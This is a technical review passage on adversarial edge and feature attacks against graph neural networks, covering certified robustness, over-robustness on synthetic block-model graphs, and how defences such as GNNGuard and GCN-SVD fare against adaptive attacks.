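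The method relies on the known result that training a very wide neural network with a particular loss produces the same classifier as training a support vector machine on a matrix of similarities between nodes. For an MLP, the similarities depend only on the features, while for a GNN they also depend on the links. Limiting the feature changes limits how much each similarity can change. An integer program then searches within these limits for a training outcome that would flip the prediction. If it finds none, the prediction is certified.

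Gosch and colleagues compared GNNs with an MLP on the two largest classes of Cora-ML and of WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, with ten labelled nodes per class. The attacker could change the features of some nodes by at most δ each. When these nodes were labelled, every GNN had a higher certified accuracy than the MLP, even if the attacker could change all the labelled nodes. A GNN trains on averages over neighbourhoods, which dilute a change to one labelled node.

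When the attacker could change only unlabelled nodes, the MLP was unaffected because it doesn't use them in training. Nearly all the GNNs still had a higher certified accuracy than the MLP on Cora-ML at budgets up to about δ = 0.1, but they lost this advantage at larger budgets. When the attacker could also change the node being classified, most GNNs again did better than the MLP, even though the attack didn't affect the MLP's training.

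On synthetic graphs with more links, a GCN had higher certified accuracy when δ was below 0.05 but much lower certified accuracy when the changes were large. Averaging over more neighbours dilutes small changes but exposes each node to more altered neighbours. Similarly, giving more weight to a node's own scores in APPNP lowered certified accuracy on Cora-ML for small changes and raised it for large ones.

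These results are good evidence that using links can protect a model against feature changes, but they don't give a reliable ranking. With only 20 labelled nodes, a GNN is likely to be more accurate than an MLP before any attack, and certified accuracy includes that lead. The proofs are also less precise at large budgets and may be more precise for some architectures than for others. A prediction without a certificate may still be robust. Running the strongest available feature attack on each model would help show how much of the difference comes from the proofs.

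### Why edges and features have no common unit

Comparing feature attacks with edge attacks is harder still, because their budgets measure different things. *ZeroGAR* illustrates this difficulty using models that classify nodes in graphs they were not trained on. Some of these models predict with a GNN, and others with a language model that receives the graph as text or special tokens. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy in percent.

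| Type of model | Edge attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 18.4 | 8.3 |
| Language model, graph as text | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Language model, graph as tokens | 2.5 | 20.3 |

Readers can compare models within each column, although the edge attack probably favours the language models because it used a GCN as the surrogate. Comparing the columns is riskier because the edge attack changed between 1 and 30 links for every target node, depending on the graph and the budget, while the text attack rewrote the texts of only 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes.

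If the reported losses are averages over these three text budgets, the attacker rewrote about 23% of the texts on average. The 8.3% loss for the GNN models would then mean that they lost roughly a third of their correct predictions on rewritten nodes, assuming that the changes didn't affect other nodes. The edge attack reached every target and caused a loss of 18.4% for these models. Rewriting the text may therefore have done more harm per attacked node than changing the links, even though the edge attack caused the larger overall loss.

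Changing a word and changing an edge differ in their effects and in the access they require, so counting each as one unit, as Nettack does, doesn't make them comparable. For example, authors can easily reword their own abstracts, but they can't easily make a well-known researcher cite them.

A fairer comparison would give the attacker a single budget B in money, working time or risk of detection:

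Σ (cost of each edge change) + Σ (cost of each feature change) ≤ B

The costs would have to come from the application and depend on which nodes the attacker controls. He et al. mention attacks on financial data that already limit the attacker to an economic budget. Wang and Gong similarly assign costs to different kinds of link, but they assumed these costs rather than measuring them. Each model would also have to be tested against attacks designed for it, with the same rule for excluding changes that alter an item's true class.

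Even without measuring the effort each kind of change takes, an experiment could report how many word changes one edge must equal in effort for the ranking of the models to change. Suppose an attacker can flip an MLP's prediction by changing three words, and a GNN's prediction either by changing eight words or by adding one edge. The GNN is easier to fool if adding the edge takes less effort than changing three words, and the MLP is easier to fool if it takes more. But if two word changes were enough to flip the GNN's prediction, the GNN would be easier to fool no matter how much effort an edge took.

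## Synthetic graphs where the right answer is known

Attack experiments normally count every changed prediction as a model error, but enough edge changes can also alter a node's most likely class. In the citation graph Cora, nobody can tell how many changes it takes to alter a paper's most likely topic, because no known rule connects topics, words and citations. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from a rule they had chosen, so they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after every edge change.

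### A graph built from a known rule

The rule, called the contextual stochastic block model, builds a graph in three steps.

1. Each node gets one of two classes, A or B, with equal probability.
2. Each node gets features from a normal distribution with mean μ for class A and −μ for class B. The two means lie K standard deviations apart.
3. An edge joins two nodes with probability p if they share a class and with probability q if they don't.

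K sets how informative the features are. At K = 0.1 the two classes look almost identical, while at K = 5 they hardly overlap. Gosch and colleagues used 1,000 nodes with 21 features each and set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15%, which gives the average node 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora. For each K they generated ten graphs and trained their models on them. Then, 1,000 separate times per graph, they added a new node and attacked its edges.

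Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the probability of each class for the new node from its features, its links and the classes of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no classifier with the same information is right more often. If the graph has equally many nodes of each class, the log-odds in favour of A are

2μ·x/σ² + (a − b) · log[ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]

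Here x is the new node's features, σ is their standard deviation, and a and b are the numbers of neighbours the node has in A and B. The logarithm is 1.44, so each neighbour in A multiplies the odds by about 4.2. The neighbours' features don't appear in the formula because they could only help to infer the neighbours' classes, which the Bayes classifier is already given.

If a node of class A has three neighbours in A and one in B, its links contribute 2 · 1.44 = 2.88. At K = 1.5 its features contribute 1.1 on average, for a total of 4.0, or odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of A. Each new link to class B subtracts 1.44, so the third one makes B the more likely class. At K = 5 the features contribute 12.5 on average, and the attacker needs eleven such links. Gosch and colleagues prove that adding links to the other class or deleting links to the node's own class changes the most likely class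 in the fewest steps. Each such change has the same effect, whichever nodes the attacker picks.

### How few edges it takes

The table shows the accuracy of the Bayes classifier and the share of nodes whose most likely class changes when the attacker adds links to the other class. All figures are percentages.

| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | Class changes after 1 new edge | After as many as the degree | After degree plus 2 |
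|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 89.7 | 14.3 | 75.7 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 1.5 | 76.5 | 93.1 | 6.8 | 49.1 | 92.9 |
| 2.0 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

At K = 1.5, a model that ignores the edges can reach at most 76.5% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for one that uses them. When the edges matter more, fewer changes to them are needed to alter a node's right answer. At K = 1.0, adding one edge alters it for 9.1% of nodes, and adding three alters it for 46.8%.

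Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack a budget of the node's degree plus two. With that budget, the most likely class changes for 99.4% of nodes at K = 1.0. According to the formula, if all of a node's neighbours share its class, adding as many false links as it has real ones cancels the evidence from the links. Two more false links then count 2.88 against the old class, and at K = 1.0 the node's own features outweigh that in only about one case in a hundred. When Gosch and colleagues let Nettack choose the edges with this budget, the most likely class still changed for 90.1% of nodes.

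Budgets for a whole graph can be even looser. Five percent of Cora's edges is 263 changes, about 67 times the average degree, and an attacker can concentrate them on a few papers.

These percentages make Nettack's near-total success on Cora harder to interpret, because most papers in Cora also have few links. They don't apply directly to Cora, though, which has seven classes and far richer features.

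### Two kinds of error

If the most likely class can change, a model can go wrong by changing its prediction too early or keeping it too long.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely class stays the same | correct | adversarial example |
| Most likely class changes | over-robust example | correct |

Let f be the model, g the reference (here the Bayes classifier), G the original graph and G' the changed one. Both definitions require f(G) = g(G), so the model's answer must be right on the original graph.

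- G' is an adversarial example if g(G') = g(G) but f(G') ≠ g(G).
- G' is an over-robust example if g(G') ≠ g(G) but f(G') = g(G).

The same GNN can make both errors. In the earlier averaging example, a target and its two neighbours all scored +1, and one link to a node at −4 flipped the prediction. If the original three nodes belong to class A and the added node to class B, the two real links still outweigh the false one in the Bayes calculation, so this is an adversarial example.

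The attacker could instead choose class-B nodes that look like class A, each scoring +0.5. The average then stays above +0.5 however many the attacker adds, so the prediction never flips. But if the target's features have average strength for K = 1.5, the third such link makes B the more likely class. The model still predicts A because it uses the neighbours' features but not their known classes.

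Gosch and colleagues used this second strategy to look for over-robustness. Their look-alike attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features most resemble its own. To measure the result, they count how many changes each prediction survives, divide by the node's degree and average over all nodes. This gives R(f). A second figure, R(f, g), counts only the changes made before the most likely class changes. The share of over-robustness is

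R_over = 1 − R(f, g) / R(f)

If a model's prediction for a node stays the same after three edges are added, but the third edge changes the node's most likely class, only the first two edges count as true robustness. The remaining one-third of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

The next table gives this share as a percentage at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's degree. GR-BCD is a greedy attack related to PR-BCD that computes gradients on the attacked model itself. Gosch and colleagues could apply it to only some of the models.

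| Model | Clean accuracy | R_over, look-alike attack | R_over, Nettack | R_over, GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 57.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 | – |
| GCN | 71.5 | 30.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| APPNP | 76.7 | 30.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 70.6 | 32.3 | 17.7 | – |
| Label propagation | 89.2 | 13.7 | 5.4 | – |
| MLP + label propagation | 88.8 | 14.8 | 6.9 | – |
| GCN + label propagation | 86.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

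Under the look-alike attack, 30.3% of the GCN's apparent robustness came from keeping an answer that was no longer the most likely one.

### Why an MLP's perfect score is partly a fault

An MLP doesn't use edges, so changing them never alters its predictions, and a conventional test gives it the highest possible score at any budget. At K = 0.5, more than a third of that score under the look-alike attack is over-robustness. The GNNs' share is close to the MLP's, which means these false links affected their predictions only a little.

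The MLP ignores the edges, which does more harm when they matter more for classification. At K = 0.5, the MLP classifies 57.2% of nodes correctly, while the Bayes classifier reaches 90.3%. At K = 5, the MLP is 99.0% accurate and only 1.3% of its robustness is over-robustness, so ignoring the edges does almost no harm.

Whether a model is wrong to keep its old answer also depends on what the edges represent. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a genuine social-media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's new links reflect a real change in who controls it, so a model that still classifies it as genuine has failed. But if a fraudster buys fake connections to good customers, he is still a fraudster, and the correct classification stays the same.

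The block model resembles the fraud case because each node gets its class before its edges, and the attack doesn't change that class. The Bayes classifier changes its answer because it assumes the original rule produced the altered graph. Someone who expected forged links could reasonably give new links less weight and keep the old answer for longer. R_over therefore measures a fault most directly where links can be trusted. Where links are easy to fake, some of the over-robustness it counts is useful protection, which an MLP has the most of.

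### Adding the known classes back in

Label propagation has the lowest over-robustness under the look-alike attack because it counts the neighbours' known classes, as the Bayes classifier does. It therefore counts a false neighbour under that neighbour's own class, even when the neighbour looks like the target's class.

One can combine this with a model that reads features. In *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, He and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model or an MLP without the graph, spread its errors on the training nodes along the edges to correct the other predictions, and then smoothed the results with label propagation. On seven of nine datasets, this was 1.0 to 4.3 points more accurate than the best GNN they compared it with, and it was slightly less accurate on Citeseer and Pubmed. They did not test it under attack. Some of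 their versions also add features computed from the graph's eigenvectors, which would give an attacker another way to change the predictions.

Gosch and colleagues used only the last step. Labelled nodes start with their known classes, the new node starts with the MLP's or GNN's class probabilities, and label propagation does the rest. Suppose an MLP gives a target a starting vote of +0.5, and the target has three neighbours voting +1 and one voting −1. If the neighbours' votes stay fixed and α is 0.9, two false links produce a tie among the neighbours and leave the score at +0.05. The third lowers it to

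0.9 · (3 − 4)/7 + 0.1 · 0.5 = −0.08

and the prediction flips at the same link as in the Bayes example with three neighbours in A and one in B. The features of the false neighbours have no influence, so the attacker gains nothing from choosing a node with an extreme score.

Adding label propagation to the GCN lowered its over-robustness at K = 0.5 from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%. At K = 1.5, the MLP with label propagation was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.3% for the GCN and 93.1% for the Bayes classifier.

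Low over-robustness alone is no proof of quality, because a model that flips at the first false link will also have little of it. Gosch and colleagues therefore calculate a second figure, R_adv = R(f, g) / R(g), which compares the model's legitimate robustness with that of the Bayes classifier. They combine the two in a harmonic mean:

2 · (1 − R_over) · R_adv / (1 − R_over + R_adv)

An MLP with R_adv = 1 and the 35.6% over-robustness in the table would score 0.78. Where the edges mattered, the MLP with label propagation generally had the best combined score. Depending on K, the best model was the MLP, label propagation or the two together, but never a GNN.

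However, the experiment partly favours the combination of an MLP with label propagation. The generating rule makes a neighbour's features irrelevant once its class is known, and label propagation could use the class of nearly every existing node. On real citation graphs with 20 labels per class, Gosch and colleagues found that label propagation alone did no better than chance. They attribute this to the shortage of labels, although Kipf and Welling reported 68% accuracy for label propagation on Cora with the same number of labels per class. The attacks were also better designed for use against GNNs. Nettack chooses its edges using a linearised GCN, and GR-BCD, which adapts to the model it attacks, was not used against the MLP with label propagation. An attacker who knew about the label propagation could look for false neighbours with few links, because their labels count for more.

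### What strong attacks still show

GNNs are vulnerable to edge changes in these graphs, where a well-chosen edge flips the GCN's prediction before the right answer changes. At K = 1.5, over-robustness made up only 2.4% of the GCN's measured robustness under Nettack and 1.4% under GR-BCD, so its predictions seldom stayed the same after the most likely class had changed.

Under strong attacks, the models also rank in nearly the same order with or without a correction for semantic change. Under Nettack, only models with very similar scores changed rank. Under GR-BCD, the corrected and uncorrected results looked similar. Conventional comparisons with strong attacks are therefore still useful for choosing between models, even if some of the measured damage was a correct response to changed evidence.

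Weak attacks are a less reliable test of robustness. When Gosch and colleagues added random links to the other class, label propagation ranked clearly last on the conventional measure. After the correction, it was the most robust method for K up to 0.5. It had changed its predictions sooner than the others because the right answers had changed. The same doubt applies to Zügner and colleagues' test with random links, in which DeepWalk lost more accuracy than the GCN. DeepWalk relies entirely on links, so it may have been responding to a real shift in the evidence.

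### Looking for semantic change in real graphs

The Bayes classifier is unknown for real graphs, so the evidence from them is indirect. Gosch and colleagues ran a version of the look-alike attack on citation graphs, linking each paper to papers from a single wrong class. On Cora-ML, the GCN's prediction for the median paper with one real link stayed the same after more than ten false links were added. When only 20 papers per class had labels, predictions for papers with one real link withstood more than 40 false links on average, based on the wrong class that required the most links. In the tests with many labels, label propagation generally changed its prediction after less than half as many false links as the GCN. Its accuracy on Cora-ML was 84.0%, compared with 87.1% for the GCN. Adding label propagation to the GCN removed many of the extreme cases and left accuracy almost unchanged at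 86.7%.

Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the GCN's most resistant predictions are over-robust. This is plausible but not certain for a paper with one real link and forty false ones. The attack picks papers with similar features, and a paper's words may identify its topic well enough to outweigh its citations.

High robustness can also reflect strong evidence. In the block model, the number of edges needed to change a node's most likely class grows with the log-odds, so the hardest nodes to flip are also those the Bayes classifier is most likely to get right. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found a similar pattern on real data. It searched for the fewest changes that would flip each node, and nodes that needed more changes had higher accuracy and confidence.

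Other researchers have tried to rule out semantic change by keeping some statistic of the graph nearly constant. Nettack's check on the degree distribution doesn't rule it out, because swapping the endpoints of edges can make a homophilous graph heterophilous without changing any node's degree. Gosch and colleagues also tested the check on a second kind of synthetic graph, in which a few nodes have very many links, and found that it made almost no difference to over-robustness.

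Later attacks often use homophily as the statistic instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports little change in the similarity between nodes and their neighbours, and treats this as a sign that its attacks are unnoticeable. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* derives an upper limit on how much its attack can change a graph's overall homophily and presents it as a formal guarantee of stealth. But an average over a whole graph barely changes when one node is attacked. Adding six false links to a single Cora paper lowers the graph's edge homophily by less than 0.1 percentage points, even if the paper had only four links before. The look-alike attack also evades similarity checks, because it picks neighbours that resemble the target.

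Attackers can also optimise against such measures. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapted attacks on Cora to score low on several of them, and the attacks kept most of their effect.

Two other studies change the attack itself. *AHSG* (2024) adds a penalty that discourages changes to the features a node's hidden representation shares with others of its class, and reports that GNNs still fail. This is evidence that true adversarial examples exist on real graphs, but a learned representation is a weaker standard than a known generating rule. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack on many nodes at once that limits the changes at each node as well as in the whole graph. The limit per node prevents the most extreme rewiring, but in the block model even one edge was sometimes enough to change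 the right answer.

### Why robustness need not cost accuracy

Under the conventional definition, robustness and accuracy conflict in these graphs. At K = 1.0, one new edge changes the Bayes classifier's prediction for 9.1% of nodes, so the most accurate classifier possible counts as vulnerable. A model whose predictions never change when edges do can be at most 68.4% accurate, compared with 91.7% for the Bayes classifier. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows the same kind of conflict for data without a graph.

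Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argued that the conflict comes from an inexact definition of an adversarial perturbation. With a modified definition, they showed that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Gosch and colleagues adapted the argument to graphs. They consider a model f that minimises

L(f) + λ · [ λ₁ L_adv(f) + λ₂ L_over(f) ]

L is the ordinary error rate on a new node. L_adv and L_over are the probabilities that an attacker can find an adversarial or an over-robust example for that node. The weights λ, λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or positive. The theorem states that every minimiser is a Bayes classifier for any choice of these weights, so demanding more robustness never requires lower accuracy.

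The Bayes classifier agrees with the reference on every graph, apart from ties, so it has no adversarial or over-robust examples and both robustness terms are zero. It also has the lowest possible ordinary error. Any model that disagrees with it on a set of graphs with positive probability has a higher ordinary error, and the robustness terms can't be negative, so that model's total is higher than the Bayes classifier's.

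The result depends on several assumptions:

- the reference g is itself a Bayes classifier;
- the set of models under consideration includes a Bayes classifier;
- exact ties between classes have probability zero;
- the attacker changes the graph around one new node, added to a graph whose other nodes all have known classes.

The second assumption is the hardest for GNNs to meet, because the Bayes classifier relies on neighbours' known classes, which a standard GNN doesn't receive when it makes a prediction. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs can represent a Bayes classifier. Even if they can, the theorem doesn't show that training will produce one. The Bayes classifier also treats the altered graph as genuine, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise forged links.

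Robustness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Gosch and colleagues prove this with a classifier that always predicts the opposite of the Bayes classifier. Both definitions of error require a correct prediction on the original graph, and this classifier never makes one, so both of its robustness errors are zero even though its accuracy is as low as possible.

In practice, reducing one of the two kinds of error can also increase the other, as research on image classifiers shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defences against changes that preserve an image's class made models worse at detecting changes that alter it. They also produced small changes that provably did not affect certified models' predictions, although people assigned the altered images to a different class.

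It also matters that the test node is new. If the test nodes are in the graph during training, a model can store the clean graph and use it instead of the attacked one. Gosch and colleagues point out in their work on adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked graphs, that such a model is perfectly robust to test-time attacks and loses no accuracy. They saw something similar when they adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora, using labels for the test papers guessed from the clean graph. The model kept almost the same accuracy under severe edge changes. It had learned to behave like an MLP and had memorised which label went with which paper's words.

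## Defences, and attackers who know them

A good defence would let a GNN use the information in real links while ignoring false ones. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes existing defences as either deleting or repairing suspicious links, or giving them less weight. Adversarial training instead trains the model on attacked graphs.

### Filtering links by similarity

Attacks tend to link nodes with different features, so GCN-Jaccard removes links of that kind before training. It compares the words of every two linked papers:

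J(u,v) = (number of words in both papers) / (number of words in at least one of them)

The defence deletes the link if J is at or below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining links. Two papers with 18 words each, four of them shared, have J = 4/32, or 0.125. With a threshold of zero, the defence deletes only links between papers that share no words.

GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the model, before every layer.

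1. It computes the cosine similarity of the current vectors of every two linked nodes. This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
2. It removes links with a similarity below 0.1.
3. It divides each remaining similarity by the sum for that node, so that the weights of a node's links add up to 1.
4. It adds a link from each node to itself, applies the exponential function to all the weights and blends them with those of the previous layer.

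The GCN layer then uses these weights in its average. Suppose a target has two real neighbours, with similarities to it of 0.6 and 0.5, and an attacker adds a false neighbour with a similarity of 0.05. GNNGuard removes the false neighbour.

If the false neighbour's similarity is 0.12, however, the defence keeps the link. Ignoring the blending and the degree weights, the two real neighbours get weights of 1.64 and 1.51, the target itself 1.28 and the false neighbour 1.10. The false neighbour therefore has 20% of the total weight, down from 25% in a plain average. If it scores −4 and the other three nodes score +1, the weighted average is almost zero, compared with −0.25 for the plain average. Most of the protection comes from the threshold, and an attacker who knows the threshold can search among the nodes that pass it. That search is still somewhat harder than it would be without the defence,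 because nodes that resemble the target are less likely to have extreme scores.

### Cleaning the graph as a whole

GCN-SVD ignores the features and weakens links that don't fit the graph's broad pattern. It applies a singular value decomposition to the adjacency matrix, keeps the largest components and trains a GCN on the matrix they form. These components describe patterns such as groups of papers that cite each other. An isolated odd link mostly affects the smaller components, so dropping them removes most of its effect.

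If two groups of ten papers are linked so that every paper has a link to itself and to all the others in its group, two components reproduce the matrix of links exactly. If an attacker adds one link between the groups and the defence again keeps two components, the false link's entry shrinks from 1 to 0.19, while the real links stay close to 1. But a real link between two obscure papers would shrink too, because the defence weights links only by how well they fit the main pattern.

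ProGNN learns a corrected graph while it trains the GCN. Its loss penalises a graph that differs from the original, has many edges, has a high-rank adjacency matrix, or links nodes with different features.

### Limiting the influence of one neighbour

Robust aggregation keeps all the links but replaces the mean with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median. In the earlier example of a target and two neighbours at +1 and a false neighbour at −4, the mean falls to −0.25 but the median stays at +1. Adding a second false neighbour doesn't change the median either. A third produces a tie, and a fourth gives the false neighbours a majority.

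A median also makes deletions more useful to the attacker. If the attacker deletes one real link and adds three false ones, the node has two neighbours at +1 and three at −4, so these four changes also give the false neighbours a majority. Under the mean, deleting the link to a neighbour at +1 had no effect in the original example.

Soft-Median-GDC uses a smooth approximation of the median, so that training can still follow gradients. It multiplies each neighbour's weight by

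e^(−c/(T·√k))

where c is the distance of the neighbour's vector from the median, k is the number of entries in the vector and T is a setting. With one entry and T = 1, the neighbour at −4 is five units from the median and gets a weight of 0.007. The weighted average is then 0.99. Before aggregating, the method also uses a version of PageRank to connect each node to others that are close to it in the graph.

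Two related designs, ElasticGNN and RUNG, change the penalty on differences between neighbours. The mean of the neighbours' values x is the value z that minimises Σ(z − x)², and the median minimises Σ|z − x|. Under the squared penalty, a neighbour's influence grows with its distance from z, while under the absolute penalty it stays the same at any distance. ElasticGNN combines the two penalties. RUNG uses a penalty that stops growing beyond a certain distance, so a very different neighbour has no influence, as if the model had deleted the link.

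### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that still work after the worst edge change δ within the budget:

min over θ, max over δ, of Σ L(f_θ(A + δ, X), y)

The sum covers the labelled nodes. In each round, the defender attacks the current model, then adjusts its weights so that the model classifies the attacked graph correctly.

Suppose the model's output for a node is γ₀ times the node's own score plus γ₁ times its neighbours' mean score. In the example above, the false link lowers the neighbours' mean from +1 to −0.67, so the prediction is correct only if the node's own score gets more than 40% of the weight. Another node has a misleading score of −1 and neighbours at +1, so its own score must get less than 50%. Any weight between 40% and 50% works for both nodes. If the attacker adds a second false link, the first node's neighbours average −1.5 and its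 own score needs more than 60%, so no weight works for both. Training against stronger attacks therefore pushes the model towards an MLP and makes it less accurate on nodes that need their neighbours.

The version of adversarial training that needs the least computation changes edges at random rather than choosing them with an attack. According to *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022), deleting random edges during training does little to protect against real attacks, while generating strong attacks for training takes a lot of computation. Gosch and colleagues wrote in 2023 that adversarial training had not yet stood out as a defence for GNNs. They changed the learning setting, which had let models memorise the clean graph, and then presented adversarial training as a state-of-the-art defence against edge changes. They also found that GNNs that learn how far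 to spread information, such as GPRGNN, can adjust to the attacks.

More recent work gives some further support. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that perturbing the model during training helped when up to 30% of edges were random additions, on both Citeseer and the heterophilous Chameleon graph. Random additions are a much weaker test than ones chosen by an attacker, however. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), detectors trained on small edge changes consistently did better than undefended ones, even when the changes were much larger than those in training.

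Adversarial training is also harder to use against poisoning because it needs a clean graph to start from. A defender who has only the poisoned graph would be training the model to keep its predictions stable under small changes to that graph.

### Attacks designed for each defence

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it wastes changes on links that the defence removes. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost all defence papers had this problem. They sorted 49 published defences by method and, before running any experiments, picked seven to attack: GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, ProGNN, GNNGuard, Soft-Median-GDC, RobustGCN and GRAND. RobustGCN represents nodes as probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight. GRAND averages features over several distances, randomly blanks out some features during training, and trains an MLP to give consistent predictions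 on the results.

They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence, and built each attack in roughly the following way.

1. Work out which changes the defence blocks, and leave them out of the search.
2. Try cheap attacks first, such as reusing edges that fooled another model or testing every possible single change.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. For poisoning, trace the gradient through training, as Metattack does.
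4. If part of the defence gives no useful gradient, replace it with a smooth approximation or switch it off during the search.
5. Choose a loss that doesn't spend budget on nodes the model already misclassifies, and tune the attack's settings.

The final test always used the complete defence. A first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour, because the attacker only has to skip links that the filter would delete. GCN-SVD took three days. The gradient of its decomposition is unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues approximated the cleaned version of an attacked graph A + δ by

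clean(A + δ) ≈ clean(A) + δ ∘ W

The symbol ∘ means that each changed entry gets its own weight from W, which estimates how much of the change remains after the cleaning. In the example with two groups of ten papers, every weight is 0.1, not far from the true value of 0.19. Links to hubs have much higher weights because hubs dominate the large components, so the attack tended to change those links. The nodes at the ends of its changed edges typically had about 20 links, compared with about two in attacks on a plain GCN.

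To measure robustness, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy against the attacker's budget and took the area between this curve and the accuracy of an MLP. They stopped at the budget where the curve falls to the MLP's accuracy, because beyond it a defender would do better to discard the graph and use the MLP. On this scale, 0 means no better than the MLP and 1 means perfect accuracy. The table gives the scores for attacks on the whole Cora-ML graph.

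| Model | Evasion, attack designed for GCN | Evasion, attack designed for this model | Poisoning, attack designed for GCN | Poisoning, attack designed for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| RobustGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
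| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Every defence looked better than an undefended GCN when the attacker didn't know about it. Against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, only Soft-Median-GDC kept a clear advantage under evasion, and no defence kept one under poisoning. Across all the tests, including attacks on single nodes, adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness by 40% on average. Under adaptive attacks on the whole graph, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it did.

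GCN-SVD's accuracy fell to 24% after a poisoning attack that changed 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% after an evasion attack that changed 5%. Random guessing among seven classes would achieve 14%. This is likely because the cleaning nearly erases the few real links of an ordinary paper but preserves a false link to a hub, which then outweighs the real ones.

The best attack also differed between defences. In attacks on single nodes, deletions made up 2% of the changes against the GCN, 14% against GNNGuard and 17% against Soft-Median-GDC. The Soft-Median-GDC result agrees with the median example, in which deleting a real link is as useful as adding a false one. GNNGuard's filter removes many added links, which makes deletions relatively more useful.

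Mujkanovic and colleagues also released their attacked graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. GCN-SVD would have passed part of the test if the collection had left out the graphs designed to defeat it.

All these scores are upper limits on robustness. Several research groups have spent years developing attacks on the GCN, so its score is probably closer to its true robustness than the defences' scores are to theirs. If so, the defences may compare even less favourably with the GCN than the table shows.

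### Why GNNGuard looks strong in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues seems to contradict these results. When Nettack could change one edge per target on Cora after training, it fooled a plain GCN on 29.6% of targets but GNNGuard on only 6.8%. Under poisoning, the figures were 33.5% and 7.5%. GNNGuard was the best defence on the three citation graphs, and even with five changes per target, the attacks fooled it on 17.6% of targets on average.

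The attackers in these tests didn't know which defence they faced and planned their changes on a fixed surrogate model, such as a GCN. Nettack tends to choose neighbours unlike the target, which are the ones that GNNGuard removes. Ngo and colleagues chose this setting because, they argue, neither side knows the other's method in practice.

Their simplest attack worked about as well against GNNGuard as attacks optimised for a different model, and sometimes better. It decides at random whether to add or delete a link, then picks a node from a random sample by a simple rule based on degree or features. Against the GCN on Cora, it fooled 13.2% of targets, less than half as many as Nettack. Against GNNGuard, it fooled 6.3%, compared with Nettack's 6.8%. On Pubmed, it did more damage to GNNGuard than any of the six optimised attacks in the evasion test.

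In Mujkanovic and colleagues' evasion tests, GNNGuard's advantage came entirely from the attacker not knowing the defence. It scored 0.39 against attacks designed for a GCN, well above the GCN's 0.21, but only 0.15 against an adaptive attack designed for GNNGuard. These scores can't be converted directly into a percentage of targets in the benchmark, because the tests attacked the whole graph with larger budgets. When only one change is allowed, GNNGuard's filter may give some protection even against an attacker who knows it, by excluding the most extreme neighbours. An exhaustive test would take little compute, since a target on Cora has only about 2,700 possible links to add or delete. One could try each on GNNGuard itself and count how many targets have a change that works.

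Ngo and colleagues compared adaptive and non-adaptive versions of PR-BCD, the block-based gradient attack, and describe the differences as marginal, but they ran this comparison only on ElasticGNN and RobustGCN. The table shows the percentage of targets that each version fooled with one change made after training. The non-adaptive version used a GCN as its surrogate, so the GCN column is close to an adaptive test.

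| Graph | GCN, non-adaptive | ElasticGNN, non-adaptive | ElasticGNN, adaptive | RobustGCN, non-adaptive | RobustGCN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.1 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 32.4 | 27.7 |
| Citeseer | 34.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Pubmed | 29.6 | 22.1 | 22.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Squirrel | 69.9 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 35.5 | 37.7 |
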